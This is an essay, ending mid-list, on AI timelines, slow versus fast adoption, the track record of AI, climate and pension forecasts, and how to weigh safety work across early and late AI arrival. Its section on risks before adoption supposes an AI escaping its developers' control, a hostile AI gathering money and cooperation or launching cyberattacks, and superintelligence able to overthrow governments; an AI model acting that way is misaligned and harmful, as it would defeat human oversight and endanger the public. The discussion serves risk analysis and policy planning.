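In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that people should think of AI as they think of electricity or the internet. They count both as "normal" technologies, so the word does not imply small effects.

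Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position in November 2026, when they founded a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on its capabilities. In their view, many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics wrongly assume that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle. They also criticise people who treat today's professions and regulations as fixed, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

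Clinical trials are an example of such a bottleneck. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but trials take years. If discovery took four years and trials took six, instant discovery would still leave a six-year wait. Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to also ask how trials could become faster, for instance by replacing some tests with computer simulations.

Software engineering is an early test of this view, because AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies. Narayanan observes that these companies still need engineers and release software only moderately faster, and that the benefit to users is still unclear. He expects the same pattern in other desk jobs. People can hand a task to AI once they understand it well enough to specify it, but they keep the work of connecting tasks, which is hard to specify.

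### One task that people still have to do

A little arithmetic shows how much such leftover work can matter. Suppose an engineering firm spends 100 hours of staff time on each bridge design. AI can speed up 90 of those hours, but the other 10 are checks that the law requires a person to make. If *h* is the share of the work that AI can't speed up, and staff do the rest *s* times as fast, output grows by a factor of

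1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

| Share AI can't speed up | Rest is 10 times faster | Rest is 100 times faster | Rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

The bridge firm is in the middle row. However good its AI becomes, it can produce at most ten times as many designs with the same staff, and only if everyone who used to draft designs can become a checker. If only the firm's licensed engineers may sign designs, and they were already fully occupied, the firm cannot produce any extra designs until it trains or hires more licensed engineers.

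The table also suggests that the largest effects could come late. Cutting the human share from 50% to 10% raises the ceiling from 2 times to 10, and cutting it from 10% to 1% raises it to 100. If AI takes over the remaining tasks one by one, an economy could look fairly ordinary until few are left. Slow growth today therefore doesn't rule out very fast growth later, provided AI does take over the last tasks.

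### Adoption and revenue in late 2026

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses about AI every two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share that had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025. The Bureau then began asking about use in any business function, which immediately raised the figure to about 18%. A chart that joins the two series would show a surge caused by the new wording.

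Under the new question, Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows AI use rising from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% at the start of October 2026. At that rate, half of businesses would be using AI by late 2029. Large firms use AI more. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, Willison (2026) found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49.

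Few businesses say AI has changed how many people they employ. In a supplement that ran from November 2025 to February 2026, 2.3% of businesses told the Bureau that AI had increased their total employment over the previous six months, 2.0% that it had reduced it, and 95.7% that it had made no difference. Most of the businesses that reported no difference did not use AI. If all the reported changes came from businesses that did, roughly a quarter of AI users saw a change, split almost evenly between increases and reductions.

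*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, gives clearer evidence because more of their firms use AI. Of these firms, 69% used it, yet nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years, so at least 85% of the firms using AI must have seen none. The executives themselves used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week. They expected it to raise productivity by a total of 1.4% over the next three years, which is far short of an industrial revolution. They also expected it to cut employment by 0.7% over that period, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

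Both surveys took place before the most capable models of 2026 came out, and executives have no special skill at forecasting AI. Effects would also be small early in either a slow or a fast transformation. Sarma and colleagues describe a "productivity J-curve", in which firms spend time and money adapting to a technology before they see the gains. The surveys are good evidence that AI had not transformed employment by early 2026, but they can't show how long that will remain true.

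AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than the number of businesses using AI. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8 times a year in early 2026. Todd likes revenue as a measure because it depends on customers thinking AI is worth paying for, which makes it hard to game.

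Part of that acceleration came from the faster-growing company making up a larger share of total revenue. Todd estimates that revenue grows about 10 times a year at Anthropic and 3 to 4 times at OpenAI. If a company growing 10 times a year has a fifth of the revenue and one growing 3.5 times has the rest, the total grows 4.8 times. Once they have equal revenue, the total grows almost 7 times a year, although neither company's growth rate has risen. Todd doubted that Anthropic could keep up its pace, partly because there was not enough computing power.

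Revenue can grow faster than adoption because existing customers use AI more heavily. A firm that drafts one email a fortnight with AI gives the same answer to the Census question as a firm that runs hundreds of AI agents. Revenue reflects the difference in use, but a firm can spend a lot on AI before its own output rises.

### Why Erdil expects 2040

Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, has moved towards earlier dates but still expects full automation later than many others in the field. When the podcaster Patel interviewed him in 2025, Erdil thought AGI was about three decades away. A forum post, *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, attributes his long timelines at the time to a belief that agency, the ability to pursue goals in varied situations, is much harder to achieve than specialised skill. By November 2026 his median estimate for full automation was 2040.

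That month Erdil debated Daniel Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast. According to Patel's summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil attributed most of the gap to differing views on a "software-only singularity", another name for a software intelligence explosion, here one that would fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Erdil did not think the evidence justified much confidence that this would happen.

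Erdil's argument concerns research inside AI companies, while Kapoor and colleagues' concerns everyone else. If Erdil is right about research, full automation comes later even if firms adopt AI quickly. The economy changes slowly even after an intelligence explosion if Kapoor and colleagues are right about institutions.

Erdil's two figures also imply that his probability is spread unevenly over time. If an explosion before 2029 led promptly to full automation, 20 percentage points of his forecast would fall within about two years, and the next 30, which bring the total to 50%, would cover more than a decade. Erdil can therefore have a median of 2040 without considering the next few years safe. He and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities did not differ hugely and that society needs a plan in either case.

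### Why Patel moved to 2030

Patel changed his mind shortly before the debate. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel was most impressed by AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In the autumn of 2026, an AI took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Patel also cites the AI companies' own figures. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who used AI most increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 worth a day to over $7,000 in one summer. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26%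 of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

Toby Ord has objected that AI can prove theorems but shows very little sign of asking powerful questions or finding new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand mathematics, so a new concept can be worth more to them than a hundred solved problems. An AI company mainly wants changes that make its models better, whether or not anyone understands why they work, and it can often test directly whether a change improves a model.

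Kapoor and colleagues dispute how far this goes. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This counts against the idea that AI can already replace researchers, but a company may not need publishable papers to improve its models. Patel's figures have a weakness too, since they show companies spending more on agents and letting Claude lead more of the work but don't measure how much those companies discover.

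### AI that speeds up its own adoption

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel concedes that current AI is worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem, he says, but it can't be his video editor. But the argument for short timelines only requires AI to become very good at one job, AI research. The companies that employ AI researchers also build the AI, so they can put a new model to work without finding a customer or waiting for a regulator.

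Patel then expects the research to produce AI that is good at everything else. He thinks a single year could bring as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. The resulting systems would learn an unfamiliar job much as a new employee does, which would shorten the product stage because nobody would have to build separate software for each occupation. Sarma and colleagues report a related argument, that very capable AI could adapt itself to each organisation and solve the problems that delay its own use.

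Patel's critics say that researchers would still need data from each field and good ways to measure general ability. He answers that many tests would be suitable, such as how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen. He also paid for a study of the data and model designs that developers used from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering data and generating it artificially, which AI researchers can do without experts from other fields. This supports Patel's view for pre-training, but learning a job such as nursing or plumbing may depend on experience that nobody has recorded.

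Even very capable AI would not remove every delay. Firms would still have to build robots and factories, patients in a trial would need time to respond to a drug, and legislators could require a human signature. Full automation of the economy could therefore come years after AI that can do any desk job.

The two sides agree on more than their dates suggest. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. But he defends the "normal technology" view "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. The experience of software companies is good evidence about AI that depends on people to specify its work, but much weaker evidence about AI that could also do the specifying.

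### Risks that arise before adoption

Slow adoption gives governments longer to prepare for unemployment or falling wages. It does not guarantee them more time to prepare for an AI that escapes its developers' control, since that could happen before the company has sold the system to anyone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's summary of Christiano's view that, if nobody slows down, there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. This forecast may be far too high, but low AI use among small businesses is not evidence that it is.

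Some of the obstacles that slow adoption could also hinder a hostile AI, which might need money, machines and people's cooperation. They would offer less protection against a cyberattack, which an AI could carry out mostly through computer networks.

Employment figures would also give poor warning. Sarma and colleagues point out that if AI improved rapidly inside laboratories while adoption stayed slow, outsiders would see little of the change until the companies released their systems. A government that waited for the Census Bureau to report large job losses could miss the period in which the danger arose. Governments would instead have to monitor how much of the research inside these companies is done by AI and how closely people supervise it.

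Narayanan comes to a similar conclusion despite expecting slow economic change. He thinks people can stay in control of AI research as long as they oversee it at enough points, and that a research process running entirely without them could end that control. He thinks regulating such a process is more important and more practical than limiting computing power.

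## How accurate the forecasts have been for AI, climate and pensions

A government can check how earlier forecasts of the same kind turned out before relying on a new one. Recent AI forecasts have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred, and nobody can yet check any of them against the arrival of AGI. Climate scientists projected global temperatures accurately decades in advance. American pension actuaries foresaw a shortfall but repeated the same errors for years.

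### AI forecasts since 2024

Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic. Advances they expected within six months usually took between six and eighteen months.

One of the largest forecasting errors was on FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems. In August 2025 Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel, predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

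Time horizons also grew faster than expected. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's members to forecast the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR reported a model with a horizon of 3.1 hours.

Cotra predicted in January 2026 that the 50% horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. A model released in February reached about 12 hours, and in March Cotra raised the estimate to over 100 hours. METR's latest figure, about 40 hours, is well above the January forecast but well below the March one. Cotra may have overcorrected, although METR has changed its tasks since then.

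A survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, produced more accurate forecasts. In it, 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had found the survey through the site's newsletter and social media posts, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened.

| Question | When the survey opened | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
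|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
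| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast looks more accurate than it was because its errors partly cancelled out. During the survey, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the top score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was around 30% too low before the announcement and around 10% too high afterwards.

The forecasters also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, which is reasonably close to 80%, but on revenue only 58% did. Revenue grew almost fivefold in a year, while many people had assumed it would double or triple. Superforecasters later made a similar error. They predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but according to Todd,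 the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

The AI Digest's forecasters overestimated both SWE-Bench scores and public concern about AI. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) acknowledged that their *AI 2027* scenario had predicted faster progress overall than occurred. On the measures they could quantify, progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. They revised this to about 75% in July 2026, when they had more data.

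These averages combine very different results. In the scenario, SWE-Bench scores rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best real model reached only 74.5%. OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation four months later than predicted, while its revenue was slightly higher than predicted. Time horizons grew at 66% of the pace shown on the team's published graph. But that graph contained an error, and time horizons grew at 104% of the pace that the team's model actually implied.

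Lifland and Kokotajlo also estimated how a slower pace would delay the rest of the scenario, in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, between December 2027 and July 2029. At 75%, it would happen between August 2027 and December 2028. They expected computing power to grow more slowly in future, so they moved the 65% estimate later, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

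Open Philanthropy found that participants in an earlier Metaculus tournament also underestimated progress on benchmarks, though they overestimated growth in computing power. In a separate tournament on existential risks, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual forecasters there failed to beat a formula that continued the current trend. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities, which gives such formulas an advantage. But Todd's account of the recent misses also suggests that forecasters should trust trends more. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one, but the new rate continued.

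### An answer 28 years early

The clearest forecasting error was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

On November 20 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

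Researchers could give a median of 2054 and still think 2026 possible. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040, which is compatible with success in 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by December 2027. Events with a 7% chance happen about one time in fourteen, so a single miss of this kind proves little. Forecasts of mathematics, programming and revenue were all too low over the same period, which is stronger evidence of a bias.

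This should make people less confident in the same researchers' late dates for HLMI. But it doesn't show that those dates are also 28 years too late, because AI is strongest at easily checked work such as proofs. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026) reported that some people wondered whether the Riemann proof marked the start of superintelligence. To show that it did, they would need evidence about work that is harder to check.

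### Why good benchmark forecasts don't settle the date

Accuracy in predicting 2025 doesn't show who is right about AGI, because Epoch AI found no significant difference between people with short timelines and people with long ones. Forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 scored slightly lower on the benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but chance could easily explain the gap.

One reason is that people can agree on next year's scores but disagree about what they mean. Before 2026, Lifland and Erdil both expected benchmarks to keep rising, but Erdil considered them weaker evidence of how close AI was to replacing workers. For example, AI passed the human experts' score on RE-Bench in 2025, yet companies still needed people to do AI research. Like METR's tasks, RE-Bench's problems are much tidier than real research, which can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks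 at once.

Most forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would have little effect on GDP and employment by now. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2060 could both have made that forecast. To learn which of them is closer, forecasters need questions that the two would answer differently, such as how much research an AI company will be able to do without human staff by a certain date.

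### Seventeen climate projections

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) compared 17 projections made since 1970 with the global temperatures observed through 2017. Ten were consistent with the record, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero. Four projected too much warming and three too little.

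A climate projection can fail in two ways. The model may have the physics wrong, so that it misjudges how strongly the climate responds to a given amount of greenhouse gas. Or the physics may be right but people emit more or less than the modellers assumed. To separate these errors, Hausfather and colleagues compared warming with the change in forcing, which is the extra energy trapped by greenhouse gases minus the cooling from other pollution, measured in watts per square metre. They calculated

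implied warming for a doubling of CO₂ = 3.7 × change in temperature / change in forcing

where 3.7 is the forcing from twice as much carbon dioxide. Suppose a modeller assumed that forcing would rise by 0.6 in a decade and projected 0.3°C of warming. Forcing actually rose by 0.4, and the temperature by 0.2°C. The projection was 50% too high, but the formula gives 1.85°C for both the model and the real climate. The modeller had the physics right and the emissions wrong. If forcing had risen by 0.6 as assumed and the temperature by only 0.2°C, the formula would give 1.2°C for the real climate, and the fault would be in the physics.

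Fourteen of the 17 projections passed this second test, including two of the three scenarios that the NASA scientist James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988. Both had projected too much warming. The third scenario, which assumed drastic cuts in emissions, failed both tests. Because it used the same model as the other two, Hausfather and colleagues attribute its failure on the second test to the test's method, which works badly when assumed emissions differ greatly from real ones.

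The second test also showed that some projections were accurate by luck. Several models from the 1970s ignored the time oceans take to absorb heat, which made the climate seem too sensitive. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too low. These errors offset each other, so the projected temperatures were about right.

A government deciding whether to cut emissions mainly needs climate models to get the physics right, because it wants to know what each choice would lead to. A city planning its flood defences also needs a good forecast of other countries' emissions, which climate models can't supply.

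The test covers only the average temperature at the Earth's surface, so it is weak evidence about whether forecasts of crop failures or collapsing ice sheets are accurate. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, called the results encouraging but noted that uncertainty remains about how sensitive the climate is. A later comparison on RealClimate found that the newest generation of models gave too wide a range of sensitivities, and suggested screening out models with implausible values.

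### Social Security's repeated errors

The United States pays state pensions through Social Security, which collects payroll taxes and holds a reserve in trust funds. Its Office of the Chief Actuary prepares a 75-year forecast, which the trustees publish every year. The office has made such forecasts since 1942. *Systematic Bias and Nontransparency in US Social Security Administration Forecasts* (Kashin, King and Soneji, 2015) was the first full evaluation of their accuracy to be published.

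Until about 2000 the financial forecasts were too high about as often as they were too low. After that, almost all the errors made the trust funds look healthier than they turned out to be. One cause was people living longer than the actuaries expected. The 2005 report predicted that men aged 65 in 2010 would live another 16.6 years on average, but the actual figure was 17.9. Every report from 1982 to 2010 underestimated men's life expectancy at birth for 2010. For men aged 65, only one of the office's 29 ranges for that year contained the true value. The office also expected too many births, and therefore too many future taxpayers.

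Kashin and colleagues argue that these errors undermine the office's advice on reforms. In 95% of its assessments, a reform's predicted effect was smaller than the office's largest forecasting error since 2000. That comparison probably overstates the problem. If pensioners live a year longer than expected, they do so with or without the reform, so much of the error cancels when the office estimates the reform's effect.

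The actuaries replied in May 2015 in *Accuracy of Mortality Projections in Trustees Reports* (Goss, Wade and colleagues, 2015). They explained that their near-term forecasts mostly extend the recent trend, so the forecasts made just before a change in trend are the least accurate. Death rates began to fall faster around 2000. They added that new data for 2011 and 2012 were very close to their latest estimates. Their explanation accounts better for why the error began than for why it lasted, since outside advisers had repeatedly recommended assuming faster gains in life expectancy. One of the trustees, writing for the Mercatus Center, a research group at George Mason University, thought the critics had their facts essentially right but disagreed with many of their interpretations.

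The errors made little difference to the main conclusion. Meyerson (2015), in *Uncertainty in Financial Projections of Social Security*, noted that the trustees expected the funds to run out in 2033. The critics' own life-expectancy forecasts would bring that forward by two years. The Congressional Budget Office expected them to run out in 2030. Experts inside and outside government agreed that a large shortfall was coming.

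Forecasts of how long a reform would last did much worse. Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2023) reports that a 1977 reform was supposed to secure the system for 50 years, but Congress had to act again in 1983. The trustees then projected that the system would stay in balance until 2058, but they later expected the funds to run out in 2033.

The trustees have since corrected one of the errors. Their 2026 report no longer assumes that the birth rate will recover, eleven years after Kashin and colleagues pointed out that the fertility forecasts were too high. The Center for Retirement Research's *Social Security's Financial Outlook* (2026) calls the change long overdue. The Washington Examiner's *Social Security outlook dimmed by still-optimistic fertility projections* reports that the projected 75-year shortfall grew from 3.82% to 4.42% of taxable wages in a year, and that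 lower fertility caused half of the increase. The Center for Retirement Research also found the trustees' new productivity and mortality assumptions unpersuasive, because they hide part of the deterioration.

### Why the records differ

| | AI | Climate | Pensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until forecasters learn the result | Months for benchmarks, unknown for AGI | A decade or more | A year for the nearest forecasts |
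| What the forecast relies on | Trends in performance, with no agreed link to AGI | Physics and assumptions about emissions | Births, deaths, wages, migration and the law |
| Forecasts checked so far | Many short-range ones, none of AGI's arrival | 17 in the main study | Yearly reports since 1978 |
| Who makes them | Companies, panels and independent researchers | Many research groups | Mainly one government office |

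Climate forecasters get the slowest feedback of the three but have the best long-range record, because the mechanism they model is stable. Carbon dioxide will trap heat in 2060 just as it does now. Pension actuaries know roughly how many people will reach retirement age, but their forecasts also depend on trends in lifespans and births, which can change direction.

AI forecasters have no comparable mechanism. They can explain why more computing power and better training have improved AI, but they have no tested formula that turns a benchmark score into a date for AGI. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of forecasts with known outcomes among the field's main weaknesses. AI forecasts can also change when AGI arrives, because a company that expects it soon may invest more and reach it earlier, or a worried government may slow the work down.

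Feedback helps only if forecasters act on it, and the actuaries repeated their errors despite having new figures every year. Their annual reports are also weaker evidence than 29 independent forecasts would be, because 29 forecasts that share one mistaken assumption are closer to one test than to 29. The Social Security Administration (2026) now publishes a breakdown of why its long-range balance has changed since 1983, but this doesn't measure how accurate the original forecasts were.

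Independent checks would make such mistakes easier to catch. Kashin and colleagues complained that the office kept many of its methods secret and that even Congress's budget office relied on its population forecasts. Meyerson noted, however, that the budget office assumed faster gains in life expectancy, so it was not wholly dependent on them. In climate science, one of the evaluators worked at the NASA institute that had produced the 1988 projections, but the team published its data and code. *AI 2027* graded its own scenario, though it too published its predictions and results. AI companies have a more serious conflict of interest, since optimistic forecasts can attract investors.

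### Discounting the risk or preparing earlier

One response to an unreliable forecast is to give the risk less weight. If nobody can say when AI will become dangerous or what form the danger will take, money spent now may buy the wrong safeguard. A government could instead raise the pension age or replace coal plants, knowing roughly what each would achieve. And if uncertainty alone justified spending, anyone could win funding by describing a disaster too vague to rule out.

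The opposite argument is that poor forecasts give people less warning. A government that trusts a forecast of 2041 can wait until the 2030s to prepare. If the forecast could be wrong by decades, the danger might arrive before the government has begun. Sarma and colleagues compare this with defence planning, in which officials prepare for a disastrous attack even if they think it unlikely and can't agree on the odds.

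Uncertainty can raise or lower the chance that AI arrives before we are prepared, depending on whether the central forecast falls after or before the time needed to prepare. Both arguments allow for only one of these effects. The table shows the chance that AI arrives before a safeguard that takes five years to build, for a precise forecast and a vague one. Under the precise forecast, the time until AI arrives has an 80% chance of being within about 25% of the central estimate. Under the vague one, it has an 80% chance of being between a third of that estimate and three times it.

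| Central estimate | Precise forecast | Vague forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years away | almost 0% | 10% |
| 3 years away | over 99% | 72% |

(The calculation assumes a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.)

Doubting a forecast of AGI in 15 years is therefore a reason to start work on the safeguard sooner, while doubting a forecast of three years means giving the safeguard a better chance of being ready in time. Someone who doubts all AI forecasts equally should worry more than forecasters who expect AGI late and less than those who expect it soon.

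If events have consistently come sooner than forecast, a government should move the expected dates earlier as well as widen the range. The recent record of AI forecasts supports moving the dates somewhat earlier, but it covers only about two years and mostly concerns tasks that a computer can check. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred over part of that period, so a correction that suits the average forecast would make the most aggressive ones less accurate.

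The strongest argument for discounting is that none of this shows that a particular safeguard would work. Sarma and colleagues respond that governments should choose plans they can adjust and decide in advance what would make them reconsider. Their suggested triggers include AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own and AI doing more than half of AI research.

Such triggers are useful only if enough time remains to act after they are met. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study on whether AI could soon progress as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts put the chance at 20% and superforecasters at 8%. If that happened, work on a safeguard that takes five years to build would have to start before the trigger was met.

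## Turning a probability over dates into a priority

Suppose a government that funds research on AI safeguards sees a 20% chance of transformative AI within ten years and an 80% chance that it comes later. Spending only 20% of the budget on safeguards for an early arrival may be far too little, because only people working now can help with that case, while people will have decades to prepare for a later one.

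### Cotton-Barratt's model

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned this idea into a model. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compared an early scenario *S*, in which roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years, with a late scenario *L*, in which it arrives 20 to 70 years away. The value of a little extra work on either scenario is

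v = p × m

where *p* is the probability of the scenario and *m* is the chance that the extra work makes the difference between failure and success.

To estimate *m*, Cotton-Barratt started from the fact that nobody knows how much work it will take to make AI safe. It might take 100 researcher-years or a million. If the amount needed is equally likely to fall in each doubling within that range, every doubling of the work adds the same amount to the chance of success. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years helps as much as going from 20,000 to 40,000. The chance of success therefore rises with the logarithm of the total work, and one more researcher-year adds an amount proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is the total work done by the time people need a solution.

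People also see near problems more clearly than distant ones, so the model includes a factor *n* for how relevant today's work will turn out to be. Comparing the two scenarios gives

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

The first fraction usually favours the late scenario, because Cotton-Barratt and most colleagues thought it more likely. The other two usually favour the early one. The table shows an example in which today's work is equally relevant to both scenarios and the problem needs between 100 and a million researcher-years.

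| | Early scenario | Late scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% | 80% |
| Researcher-years by the deadline | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Chance that the work succeeds | 25% | 58% |
| Gain from one more researcher-year, if the scenario happens | 0.0109 points | 0.00054 points |
| Gain after multiplying by the scenario's probability | 0.0022 points | 0.00043 points |

An extra researcher-year is five times as valuable in the early scenario as in the late one, even though the early scenario is only a quarter as likely. This advantage shrinks as more people work on the early scenario. Every extra researcher-year should go there until its total reaches 5,000, when the advantage disappears. The late scenario's total is 20,000, so the two totals then match the probabilities of 20% and 80%. Total effort over the years should therefore be proportional to the probabilities, but today's effort should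 lean towards the early scenario because people in later decades will supply most of the work on the late one.

### Estimates from 2015

Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at the institute to estimate each ratio. Eight people estimated the first, and five estimated each of the others.

| Ratio | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, early to late | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work, early to late | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
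| Total work by the deadline, late to early | 10 | 1.4–30 |
| Work done so far, late to early | 3 | 1–10 |

Multiplying the first three medians gives 3.3, so extra work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable. This result is fragile, because changing only the third ratio from its lowest estimate to its highest moves the product from 0.5 to 9.9.

The model also assumes that work done today has no effect on how much people do later. Cotton-Barratt therefore built a second model with the opposite assumption, in which attention to each problem grows exponentially from the work already done. If someone increases the total so far by 1%, it stays 1% higher from then on. With logarithmic returns, that 1% adds the same chance of success whenever the deadline comes, so the advantage of a short deadline disappears. What matters is how large a share one researcher-year is of the work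 so far, and the formula becomes

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

where *h* is the work done to date. The medians give 0.66, which makes late-scenario work about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models and concluded, tentatively, that people were doing too little about early arrival. One reason to expect such neglect is embarrassment. If AI does not come soon, a person who spent twenty years preparing for it will seem to have wasted them.

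The "early" period in the 2015 paper ends in 2035, and forecasts have since moved towards it. If the two scenarios were equally likely and nothing else had changed, the models would give 15 and 3, both in favour of early-scenario work. But far more people now work on AI safety, so the other estimates are out of date too.

### What the example leaves out

The figure of five depends heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns, as Cotton-Barratt warned. The next table uses the same probabilities and researcher-years but varies how quickly returns diminish.

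| Chance of success rises with | Value of early work relative to late work |
|---|---|
| The amount of work | 0.25 |
| Its square root | 1.1 |
| Its logarithm | 5 |

Work on the early scenario could also be worth nothing. If even the easiest version of the problem needs 5,000 researcher-years and a project will reach only 1,000 before the deadline, the project will fail with or without one more researcher. Someone who believes this should work on the late scenario or try to delay the early one.

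In the example, each piece of work is useful in only one scenario. But a method for detecting deception in today's AI systems might still help in 2045. If early-scenario work kept half its usefulness in the late scenario, its advantage would rise from 5 to 5.5. One reader of Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* expects work aimed at short timelines to transfer well to long ones, and better than the reverse.

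Preventing an AI takeover may also be worth more in one scenario than in another, because its value depends on how good the surviving world is. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares futures in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. In Forethought's two sets of estimates, the surviving world is 30% to 50% more valuable in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, mainly because a rapid transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. In the example, this would reduce the early scenario's advantage from 5 to between 3.3 and 3.8.

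Forethought stresses that the estimates are rough and could have reversed the order if made on a different day. Its advice is more robust because it depends on what each person has to offer. Experienced researchers can start immediately, so they may do the most good by preparing for early arrival. Funders may do more good by preparing for arrival around 2035, since new organisations need time before they can spend large sums well.

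### Which kinds of work should come first

A year before Cotton-Barratt's paper, Ord (2014) argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that direct research on a distant danger is usually worth more if people do it later, because of what he called "nearsightedness". Someone who spends a decade on one approach to AI safety may discover that the danger lay elsewhere, or that other people would have solved the problem anyway.

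The history of AI since 2014 supports Ord. When he wrote his book on existential risk, published in 2020, the leading systems were game-playing agents trained to beat an opponent. Language models then replaced them. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord points out that these models were not agents by default and had absorbed a great deal about human values from text, so the danger he had described no longer directly applied. Developers have since turned language models into agents, and some of the older work may be relevant again, but nobody could have planned on that in 2014.

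Other kinds of work are worth more if people do them early:

- Changing course saves more effort the sooner it happens.
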